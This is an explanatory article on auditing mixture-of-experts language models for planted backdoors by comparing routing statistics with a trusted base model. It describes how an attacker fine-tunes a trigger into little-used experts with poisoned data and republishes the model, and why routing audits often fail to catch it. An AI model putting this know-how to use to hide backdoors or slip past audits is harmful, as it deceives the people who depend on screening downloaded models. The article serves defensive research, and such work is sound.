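# Detecting backdoors in mixture-of-experts models through routing statistics

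## Experts, routers and backdoors

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network, now usually a language model, in which layers contain many parallel sub-networks and each piece of input passes through only a few of them. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. An examiner can look for backdoors through routing statistics by comparing which sub-networks a suspect model and a trusted model use on ordinary text, and judging whether the difference points to tampering. There is little evidence that this works. In the main controlled test so far, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, planted a backdoor in one model for one task. The routing counts did not distinguish the tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from one trained the same way without malicious data.

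### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one, called experts, and a small router picks the few that will run.

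For a single token the computation goes like this. The hidden state $q$ arrives at the layer. The router multiplies it by a matrix of trained weights, which gives one score per expert, and keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k routing). A softmax, a function that maps any list of numbers to positive numbers adding up to 1, turns scores into gate weights. Each of the $k$ experts then processes $q$, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds up the results. The other experts do no work on this token, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses at any one moment. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, lightly simplified, the output is

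$$h(q) = h_{\text{shared}}(q) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k(q)} \alpha_i(q)\, E_i(q)$$

where $E_i(q)$ is the output of expert $i$, $\alpha_i(q)$ is its gate weight, and $\mathcal{I}_k(q)$ is the set of selected experts. The first term covers experts that run on every token. Many models have none, and then it is zero.

In a layer with 8 experts and $k = 2$, the router might give experts 1 to 8 the scores 0.3, −0.8, 2.0, 0.1, −1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2. Experts 3 and 6 have the two highest scores. A softmax over 2.0 and 1.0 gives them gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 returned (1, −2) and expert 6 returned (3, 0), the layer's output would be 0.73 × (1, −2) + 0.27 × (3, 0) = (1.54, −1.46). Real outputs have thousands of entries but are computed the same way.

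Models differ in whether they apply the softmax before or after selecting experts. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) applies it only to the selected scores, as above. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., 2024) applies it to all the scores before selection, which would give the same token gate weights of 0.47 and 0.17. Experts 3 and 6 are selected either way, so the order affects a log of gate weights but not a log of selections. Selection is also all-or-nothing. Raising expert 7's score from 0.6 to 0.9 would leave the log of selections unchanged, while raising it to 1.1 would replace expert 6 with expert 7.

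The model repeats this for every token at every MoE layer. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer is unrelated to expert 3 in the next.

### Three models, shared experts and load balancing

Wang and colleagues ran their attack on three open models released between December 2023 and September 2024. The models are small by today's standards, but they have quite different designs. Mixtral-8x7B comes from the French company Mistral AI. OLMoE-1B-7B comes from the Allen Institute for AI and has 16 layers, according to *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025). *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has 28 layers, all but the first of which contain experts.

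| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts per layer | Parameters: total / used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 billion / 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 billion / 1.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16.4 billion / 2.8 billion |

The number of experts affects how much we can learn from routing. A Mixtral layer has 28 possible pairs of experts for each token, while an OLMoE layer has more than 4.4 billion possible sets of eight.

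DeepSeek-MoE-16B's shared experts process every token, whatever the router's scores are. They are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. When Dai and colleagues switched off the one shared expert in a smaller version of the model and let each token use one more routed expert instead, the model's prediction error (its loss on a standard text collection) rose from 1.808 to 2.414. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried a shared expert, found it slightly harmful, and left it out of OLMoE. A shared expert's activation frequency, the fraction of tokens it processes, is always 1, so it adds no information to routing statistics.

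Left to itself, a router tends to collapse onto a few favourites. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any safeguard, its first MoE layer initially sent all tokens to a single expert. A second expert came into use later and the rest stayed almost idle. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to keep small alongside the main objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

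Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the probability that the router assigns to that expert over the batch. The sum is large when tokens and probability are concentrated on the same few experts, so reducing it spreads the tokens across more experts. OLMoE was trained with a weight of 0.01 on this penalty.

Load balancing evens out expert usage over the broad mixture of text in pretraining, but usage can still be uneven on a narrow set of prompts. On AGNews, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, Wang and colleagues found highly uneven usage in Mixtral and OLMoE, with some experts rarely selected. A rarely used expert is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

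### Backdoors and the model supply chain

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early account of the threat in *BadNets*. They built image classifiers that scored very well on the user's own test data but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Geigel in 2013. In language models the trigger is often a rare word or a short phrase, but *You Are the Trigger* also cites backdoors triggered by pieces of text scattered over a conversation, and one triggered by further fine-tuning of the model. The triggered behaviour can be almost anything. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless case in which fixed sequences make a model continue English prompts in French or German.

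The standard measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. In a classification task, Wang and colleagues count only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, because otherwise a correct answer could count as a successful attack. The attacker also wants the model to do well on inputs without the trigger. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral (continued its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples) to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In 1% of the training examples, they inserted the trigger and a false "Positive" label. The attack success rate was 99.8%, and the model classified 97.8% of ordinary sentences correctly, against 97.4% for a counterpart trained without the poisoned examples, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

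Most people who use a large model did not train it. They download it from a public platform such as Hugging Face, often in a version that someone else has fine-tuned from the original release. In the supply-chain setting, an attacker takes a clean public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and republishes it as a harmless or improved version. After that, the attacker cannot control how others run the model and only needs to get the trigger into an input to activate the backdoor.

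There is some evidence that this happens. *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a backdoor detector for text models, reports a scan of 49 popular models on Hugging Face that flagged three as potentially backdoored. Two of them made hardly any errors on follow-up tests, so those were probably false alarms. The third was a toxic-comment classifier, not an MoE model, with over 190,000 downloads in the preceding month. The researchers hypothesized that it contained a real backdoor. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that people can deploy a downloaded checkpoint without screening how its weights behave.

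### What the examiner has and lacks

Someone examining a downloaded model (the suspect model) has its weights and can record any internal quantity while it runs. The examiner usually also has a reference model, the public base from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Ordinary prompts are easy to obtain, but the examiner doesn't know the trigger and won't find it by guessing, because Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences and 33 trillion three-token sequences.

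Running the model on ordinary text and checking for odd output is not much better. Wang and colleagues gave each of their backdoored models 2,464 trigger-free inputs, consisting of news, code, chat, long documents and text in several languages. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the attacker's output, and DeepSeek-MoE-16B produced it once. Another approach lets the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that it will output a memorised trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one sample in 512 was related to it. That backdoor responds to a theme and a tone of writing, which is hard to detect with a method that relies on memorised strings, but an examiner cannot know in advance which kind of backdoor is present.

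So researchers have turned to the inside of the model, and some read the weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without experts. The method did worse against models trained with a penalty designed to defeat it. Other methods raised false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, which combines weights with other evidence, labelled four of five backdoored models correctly, but rated the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports a detector that uses the sizes of certain weights. It caught 91% of the tampered checkpoints in its test set and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones.

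### Why routing looked promising

An MoE model's routing choices can also be recorded, and they are more convenient to work with than its hidden states. Mixtral's hidden state has 4,096 numbers per layer, so a full record for one token runs to about 131,000 numbers over 32 layers. The routing record for that token is 64 whole numbers identifying the chosen experts. These can be counted without scaling or interpretation, and the counts for a batch of prompts fit in a short table. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses 1,024 numbers to summarise a prompt's routing through a model with 16 layers of 64 experts, and describes the result as a fingerprint.

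Each count also refers to a specific block of weights. If expert 6 in layer 12 looks odd, the examiner can compare its weights with the base model's, replace it with the base model's copy, or switch it off and see what changes. A strange pattern in a hidden state doesn't identify a particular block of weights in this way. Routing statistics became more appealing once Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, and Wang and colleagues showed that a backdoor can exploit the routing itself. If the malicious behaviour depends on a handful of experts, a table of expert usage seems an obvious place to look for it.

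It is not clear how much of a text's content the routing reflects. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral's expert usage was very similar across scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. The patterns they did find followed the form of the text, such as indentation in program code always going to the same experts. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, found experts in OLMoE that specialised by subject and by vocabulary, so the answer seems to vary from model to model. A more basic limit is that the routing log records only which experts ran, not what they computed. Someone who alters the weights inside expert 6 but leaves the router's scores in that layer alone changes the layer's output without changing its log. The alteration could show up only in the logs of later layers, if the changed output affects their routers.

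### Auditing a checkpoint and auditing an input

Routing records could be used for two tests. A checkpoint audit tests whether someone has tampered with a model by running the same prompts through the suspect and reference models and comparing their routing. It gives one verdict on the model, ideally before deployment. An input audit tests whether a particular input contains a trigger by comparing its routing with that of other inputs to the same model, and it would have to run whenever the model is in service.

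An input audit has an advantage because any trigger is in the text being examined, but the only result for this kind of attack is poor. On Mixtral and AGNews, Wang and colleagues combined two routing measures with a measure of the size of the experts' outputs, and tried to distinguish 200 triggered prompts from the same 200 prompts without the trigger. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.576. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) At a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean prompts, it flagged 9% of the triggered ones.

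The main subject here is the checkpoint audit, which checks whether a freshly downloaded model has a backdoor. It is in one respect the harder test, because the examiner's prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor stays dormant. The audit therefore has to rely on side effects of the attacker's training that show up on ordinary text, and honest fine-tuning also leaves side effects.

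## Measuring how often each expert is used

A checkpoint audit starts with a routing profile of each model, which records how often each expert in each layer is activated on a fixed set of prompts. The examiner chooses the prompts, runs both models on exactly the same tokens, logs the experts that each router selects, and counts them. The counts also depend on the text, which tokens the examiner includes, and the software that runs the models, so a careless choice can produce different profiles for two models with identical weights.

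### From prompts to counts

The examiner converts the prompts to tokens once and gives both models the same lists. A hook, which is a small piece of code attached to each router, copies the router's choice of experts while the model runs. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to run MoE models faster, used such hooks. Its script searched the model for every router, and each hook saved the selected experts' ID numbers to disk, along with the layer and the token's position. One hundred exam-style prompts produced records for 119,952 token positions.

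Some software can report the selected experts without hooks. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, the widely used program SGLang can return them alongside the text it generates. The record takes one 32-bit integer for each expert selected in each layer, for every token. For OLMoE, this is 512 bytes per token, or about 5 megabytes for 10,000 tokens.

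Wang and colleagues compute the activation frequency of expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{j=1}^{T_s} \mathbf{1}\left(i \in \mathcal{K}_{s,j}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of prompts, $T_s$ is the number of tokens in prompt $s$, and $T$ is the total number of tokens over all prompts. The set $\mathcal{K}_{s,j}^{(\ell)}$ contains the $k$ experts that the router in layer $\ell$ selects for token $j$ of prompt $s$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if expert $i$ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. The formula counts the tokens that went to expert $i$ and divides by the total number of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated usage from 200 clean examples per task.

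Each token adds 1 to the counts of $k$ experts in a layer, so the counts add up to $kT$ and the frequencies to $k$. In Mixtral, the eight frequencies of a layer sum to 2 and average 0.25, while in OLMoE the 64 frequencies sum to 8 and average 0.125. The frequencies in a layer therefore can't change independently. If fine-tuning raises one expert's frequency by 3 percentage points, the frequencies of the other experts in its layer must fall by a total of 3 points, so a fall in an expert's usage doesn't imply that anyone altered that expert.

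Some researchers divide by the number of selections instead of the number of tokens, which makes the experts' shares in each layer sum to 1. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) does this, and multiplying its figures by $k$ makes them match the formula above. The busiest expert on harmless prompts, in layer 15, had a share of 0.298. Since Mixtral selects two experts per token, that expert processed about 60% of the tokens.

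### Counts, probabilities and gradients

A count doesn't show how close the router's decision was. To capture this, an examiner can log each expert's gate probability before selection (the softmax over all the experts' scores) and average it over tokens. The two measures can behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues recorded both in their backdoored models at the attacked layer, on 500 prompts with and without the trigger. An examiner doesn't have the trigger, but the figures are useful for comparing the measures.

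| Model and expert | Average gate probability, without → with trigger | Activation frequency, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, expert 5 | 13.35% → 14.30% | 19.58% → 22.82% |
| Mixtral, expert 7 | 10.91% → 10.47% | 22.35% → 21.03% |
| OLMoE, expert 7 | 1.24% → 1.45% | 1.87% → 7.80% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, expert 45 | 1.41% → 1.74% | 2.98% → 7.56% |

In OLMoE, the average probability of expert 7 rose by about a sixth, while its activation frequency more than quadrupled. With 64 experts, a probability of a few percent can put an expert in the top eight, so a small rise on tokens where it had narrowly missed the top eight adds many selections. Ranking experts by average probability can also give a different order from ranking them by use. In the Mixtral rows without the trigger, expert 5 had a higher average probability than expert 7, but the router selected expert 7 more often.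 An expert can reach a high average by scoring very highly on a minority of tokens and just missing selection on many others.

An expert's average routing probability changes smoothly and reflects the tokens for which it was almost selected, even if it never runs. Selection counts show which experts' weights took part in the computation. An examiner can collect both in the same run, although storing every score in OLMoE takes 64 numbers per token and layer instead of eight.

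A third option is a gradient-based score, which Siddiky compared with counts on Mixtral. It measures how strongly the model's prediction error on a text responds to small changes in each expert's router weights. On harmless prompts, it took an average of 151 of Mixtral's 256 combinations of layer and expert to make up 80% of the total count, but only 52 to make up 80% of the total gradient score. Siddiky concludes that importance is much more concentrated than use.

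Part of that contrast comes from the arithmetic. Siddiky scaled the counts so that every layer contributes the same total, and no Mixtral expert can take more than half of its layer's selections, because each token goes to two different experts. The counts would therefore need at least 52 combinations to reach 80%, however uneven the routing was. The gradient scores had no such limit and were concentrated in the last layers, where the largest score was about 93 times the largest in the first layer. Each group also had only ten prompts. A gradient score depends on what the experts compute as well as on how often they run, so it doesn't measure usage, though it might be useful as separate evidence about a suspect model.

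### Choosing the prompts

The choice of text can greatly change how often an expert is used. In OLMoE, Wang and colleagues found an expert that processed 4.5% of tokens on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, which ranked it 55th of the 64 experts in its layer. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise, the same expert processed 72.3% of tokens and ranked first. A second expert's share rose from 9.9% to 55.5%. Two profiles are therefore comparable only if they come from the same prompts, and a profile made from one kind of text is a poor guide to the model's routing on another.

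Choosing prompts would be easier if we knew what experts specialise in. Mixtral's developers found that routing follows the form of a text, whereas OLMoE's found experts that specialise in particular subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that both accounts are incomplete. They had one language model describe what each of several hundred experts does, based on samples of text, and had another score the descriptions on fresh examples. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

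If that is right, a wide range of subjects isn't enough. News articles on twenty subjects may contain no LaTeX brackets. An expert that closes such brackets would then have almost no recorded usage in either model, and the audit would miss any change in it. *EAQuant* (2025), a paper on compressing MoE models, reports very uneven usage in all three of the models that Wang and colleagues attacked, with many experts receiving few tokens. A sensible prompt set would therefore vary in form as well as subject, with code, tables, dialogue and several languages alongside prose, and would include the task the suspect model is advertised for. The examiner can then look for experts with very low counts in both models and add text that uses them.

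### Choosing the tokens

Software usually processes several prompts at once and fills the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The routers may process these too, so if the software extends a 40-token prompt to 100 tokens, 60% of its routing record could describe padding. Wang and colleagues count only the real tokens.

Chat templates cause a similar problem. A template surrounds the user's text with fixed markers that show who is speaking. The markers can be a large share of the tokens in a short prompt, and because they are the same every time, they keep adding to the counts of the same few experts. A fine-tuned model may also come with a template that its base model never used. The examiner should apply the same template, or none, to both models, and can count the markers separately from the text.

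Markers left out of the count still influence the routing of later tokens, because attention carries information forward. The examiner can, however, make sure that the counted tokens are the same on both sides of the comparison. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) did this when they compared a model's routing on questions with and without a supporting document. They focused on the question's tokens, which appeared in both versions, so a difference in usage could not simply come from the document's own words.

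Text that the model generates is harder to handle than the prompt. Routing on responses may be of interest in its own right, and *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied only tokens that each model had generated itself while solving problems. In an audit, however, comparing the suspect model and its base model on their own responses would mix differences in routing with differences in wording. If the suspect model has learned to answer "Positive" or "Negative" and its base model writes a paragraph instead, the two logs would cover different words, which use different experts even if the routers are identical. A single different word early in a response can also change all the text after it.

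The remedy is to have one model write the responses and then run the same text through both models. Text written by the suspect model resembles what it will produce once deployed, while text written by the reference model is free of anything the attacker trained into the suspect. Neither is obviously better, and an examiner can use both and keep the results separate.

Each layer also needs its own counts, because experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. Averaging a measure of change over layers is valid, but it weakens a signal confined to a few layers. If only one of Mixtral's 32 layers changes, the average is a thirty-second of that layer's change.

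Expert numbers are arbitrary even within a layer. Swapping experts 3 and 6 along with their router weights would change the routing log but not the model's outputs. Two separately trained models therefore have no common numbering, even if their designs are identical, and comparing expert 3 in one with expert 3 in the other is meaningless. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the numbering of its base model. The examiner can confirm this by checking that each expert's weights are closer to those of the base expert with the same number than to those of any other base expert.

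### Sampling error

Any set of prompts is a sample, and another set of the same kind would give slightly different frequencies. Suppose an expert processes 200 of 10,000 tokens, a frequency of 2%. If the tokens were independent of one another, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, would follow from the binomial formula:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{10{,}000}} = 0.0014$$

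That is 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

The real error is usually larger, because tokens from one prompt are not independent. They share a subject, a format and often a vocabulary. Neighbouring tokens also tend to use the same experts. "Mixtral of Experts" reports that this repetition is much more common in layers 15 and 31 than in the first layer. One hundred tokens from a single prompt therefore give a less precise estimate than one hundred tokens from a hundred prompts.

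A sample of 100 prompts of 100 tokens each could produce those 200 selections in different ways. The expert might process two tokens in every prompt, or it might process 50 tokens in each of four prompts and none in the other 96, as could happen if four prompts contain LaTeX. In both cases the frequency is 2% and the binomial formula gives the same standard error. But in the second case the frequency depends on how many LaTeX prompts happened to be in the sample. Another sample might easily contain two or seven of them, which would make the frequency 1% or 3.5%.

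The bootstrap takes this into account by resampling whole prompts. Sakthivel and colleagues computed their intervals in this way, and gave the dependence between tokens as the reason. For each prompt $s$, the examiner keeps the number of tokens $T_s$ and the number that went to expert $i$ in each model, $c_{i,s}^{\text{sus}}$ for the suspect and $c_{i,s}^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference. From 100 prompts, the examiner draws 100 at random with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice or more and others not at all. For this list $S^*$, the difference in usage is

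$$\Delta_i^* = \frac{\sum_{s \in S^*} \left( c_{i,s}^{\text{sus}} - c_{i,s}^{\text{ref}} \right)}{\sum_{s \in S^*} T_s}$$

The examiner repeats the draw several thousand times and sorts the results. Dropping the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% leaves a 95% interval for the difference.

For a single model's frequency in the example above, the bootstrap standard error is zero for the evenly spread expert and 0.98 percentage points for the concentrated one, which is seven times the binomial estimate. The bootstrap interval for the concentrated expert runs from 0.5% to 4%.

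Each draw must use the same prompts for both models. If a draw includes a lot of LaTeX, the frequency rises in both models and most of the rise cancels out in the difference. Wang and colleagues paired their prompts this way when they compared routing with and without the trigger, using 10,000 resamples. In OLMoE, the combined average gate probability of the two attacked experts rose by 0.29 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.30, so pairing can make small changes measurable.

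The bootstrap can understate the uncertainty for rarely used experts. If an expert is never selected in any prompt, every resample gives a frequency of zero and the interval has no width, although the true frequency is only known to be low. The interval also covers only the variation from the choice of prompts, not the variation between fine-tuning runs.

### Differences that come from the software

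A model with the same weights can route the same text to different experts depending on which program runs it. The best measurements of this effect come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good answers. One program often generates the answers while another updates the weights, and discrepancies between the two can make training collapse.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs when two programs run the same model. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 MoE layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each. The model answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, and they then ran the finished text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of routing decisions differed. The selected experts differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in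 about six layers per token on average. An examiner who ran the suspect model in one program and the reference in the other would therefore find a difference for nearly every token, even if the suspect model had not been tampered with or fine-tuned.

This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the program, the hardware, and how many prompts the machine processes at once. The rounding differences slightly change the outputs of a model without experts, but in an MoE model they can change which of two nearly tied experts runs.

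Near ties are common between the last expert selected and the first one left out. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between their scores in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median was between 0.047 and 0.078, which means the selected expert was only about 5% to 8% more probable than the other.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is routing replay, in which the training program reuses the expert selections recorded during generation. *Relax* (2026), which presents another training system, reports replay reduced the mismatch in output probabilities between the two programs by about 38%. Replay would not help in an audit, because it would impose one model's routing on the other and erase the difference the examiner wants to measure.

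Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, has a larger effect, and many people download models in this form. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found that 4-bit compression changed the set of selected experts for 40–57% of combinations of layer and token. Sakthivel and colleagues found that it replaced on average 0.53 of OLMoE's eight selected experts. These results are consistent if most of the changed sets differ by only one expert. Most swaps also seem to be between closely ranked experts. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that even with 2-bit compression, 95.9% of the experts that were no longer selected still ranked among the 16 most probable.

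Quantization should change activation frequencies less than it changes individual selections, because an expert that loses some tokens may gain others. Each swap lowers one expert's count by 1 and raises another's by 1, so 0.53 swaps per token can change the frequencies in a layer by at most 1.06 in total, or an average of 1.7 percentage points for each of the 64 experts. The true figure is probably well below this, but the limit is about twelve times the standard error of 0.14 points in the earlier example, so it is not safe to ignore quantization. The effect is also likely to be uneven. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that quantization disproportionately changes rare combinations of expert and token. This is a problem because the attack by Wang and colleagues targets little-used experts.

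Two compressed copies of the same model may also differ, depending on the quantization method and the code. *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) presents a method designed to preserve the original routing. In the best case, its agreement with the full-precision model was over 11% higher, in relative terms, than a standard method's. The quantization library that Sakthivel and colleagues used compresses OLMoE's routers but skips those of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which the model's code stores differently. They also found that newer versions of a popular model-loading library made the quantization step skip the experts without warning.

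So the examiner should run both models with the same software version, hardware, precision and grouping of prompts. If the suspect model exists only in compressed form, the fairest comparison is with a copy of the reference compressed by the same method. *PR2* (2026), another paper on routing replay, separates changes in a model's output probabilities into a part caused by the software and a part caused by updated weights. An examiner can estimate the software part of a routing difference by running the reference model twice, for instance with the prompts grouped differently, and comparing the two profiles. A difference of that size between the suspect and the reference is not evidence that the weights have changed.

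## Comparing two routing profiles

After obtaining both profiles, the examiner needs to quantify the difference between them. Researchers use several measures for this, which can give different answers about which of two suspect models has changed more, mainly because they weight rarely used experts differently. This weighting matters because the attack by Wang and colleagues deliberately modifies experts that are rarely used on the target task.

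The following figures are invented. They describe one layer with 8 experts and $k = 2$.

| Expert | Reference | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In suspect A, the share of tokens processed by expert 8, a rarely used expert, has quadrupled from 2% to 8%, and expert 1's share has fallen by the same 6 percentage points. The changes in suspect B are broader. Six experts' shares have shifted by 3 to 6 points, but expert 8's is unchanged.

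Several of the measures need numbers that add up to 1, so the examiner first divides every frequency by $k$. The resulting share of expert $i$ is $p_i$ in the suspect model and $b_i$ in the reference model. For example, expert 8 has a share of $b_8 = 0.01$.

### Measures that follow the busy experts

Total variation distance is the simplest measure. It adds up the changes in share, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

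$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - b_i|$$

The total variation distance between two profiles is the smallest fraction of selections that would have to move to another expert to turn one profile into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no expert in common. The distance is 3% for suspect A and 6.5% for suspect B. A change of one percentage point counts the same whether the router selects that expert often or rarely.

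*Router Drift Control* (2026), which presents a method for stabilising reinforcement learning, uses total variation to compare how two programs route the same response. It calculates the distance in each layer, averages over layers, and discards the few responses with the largest averages before updating the model. It ranks each response only against others of similar length, which is sensible because short texts give noisier counts. Total variation can also be applied to the router's probabilities for a single token, and *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses it this way to measure how much probability the router discards when it keeps only the top $k$ experts.

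*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) compares expert shares in a base model and adapted versions of it on identical tokens, as an audit would. It also reports the busiest expert's share and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Both show how uneven a profile is, but neither would change if two experts exchanged their frequencies, so they can't replace a distance between profiles.

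Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow in a space with one dimension per expert, and measures the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(p, b) = \frac{\sum_i p_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical profiles score 1. Dividing by $k$ doesn't change the score, because the formula cancels any common factor. The most used experts dominate the sums, so routing to a rarely used expert can change a lot with little effect on the score.

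Cosine similarity also tends to be high for profiles that have little in common, because frequencies are never negative. A model that spread its tokens evenly over all eight experts would score 0.917 against the reference in the example, despite having no preference among experts. This baseline depends on the model and the text. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* reports average similarities in OLMoE of 0.84 between prompts of the same kind and 0.62 between prompts of different kinds, such as code and stories. Simulated random routing with balanced loads scored between the two. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means very little unless one knows what unrelated profiles would score.

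Subtracting the average from each profile before taking the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, which removes most of this problem. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning of Mixture-of-Experts*, show how much the two measures can differ. They generated text from fine-tuned models with an almost empty prompt, then used it to try to reconstruct how the models use their experts on the training data. One reconstruction for Mixtral had a cosine similarity of 0.901 with the true usage, which might have looked like a success, but its Pearson correlation was −0.004, so it didn't show which experts were busier than average. Their best Mixtral reconstruction by correlation reached 0.558, with a cosine of 0.984.

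Rank correlation discards the sizes of the frequencies and keeps only their order. If $d_i$ is the difference between expert $i$'s rank in the two models and there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

In suspect A, experts 1 and 2 have swapped places, which gives $\rho = 0.976$. Expert 8's usage has quadrupled, but this doesn't affect $\rho$ because the expert still ranks last. Comparing only the most used experts, as Wang, Li and Li do, would also miss this change. They count an expert as dominant if its usage exceeds 80% of the highest in its layer, and expert 8 is far below that threshold in both models.

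Some evidence suggests that expert ranks are insensitive in real models too. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked experts and the neurons inside them by importance, a score that combines the gate weight with the size of a neuron's contribution. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the order of the experts was comparatively stable while the order of the neurons kept changing. Later in training, even the order of the neurons hardly changed, with median rank correlations between checkpoints of 0.997 to 0.998. These ranks measure importance, not usage, but they suggest that a rank correlation close to 1 is weak evidence that nobody has altered an expert.

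### Measures that follow the rare experts

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares shares by their ratio. The divergence of the suspect from the reference is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, b) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0 for identical profiles and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In suspect A, expert 8 contributes $0.04 \ln 4 = 0.0555$, expert 1 contributes $0.17 \ln 0.85 = -0.0276$, and the other six experts contribute 0, for a total of 0.028 nats.

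The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Measuring the reference from suspect A gives 0.019 instead of 0.028, because the large ratio for expert 8 is now multiplied by its small share in the reference. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the original model first. It compares router probabilities instead of counts, and only for the last token of each harmful instruction. The defence built on this measure divides the router's scores by an adjustable temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probabilities on the top-ranked experts, so the divergence depends more on them.

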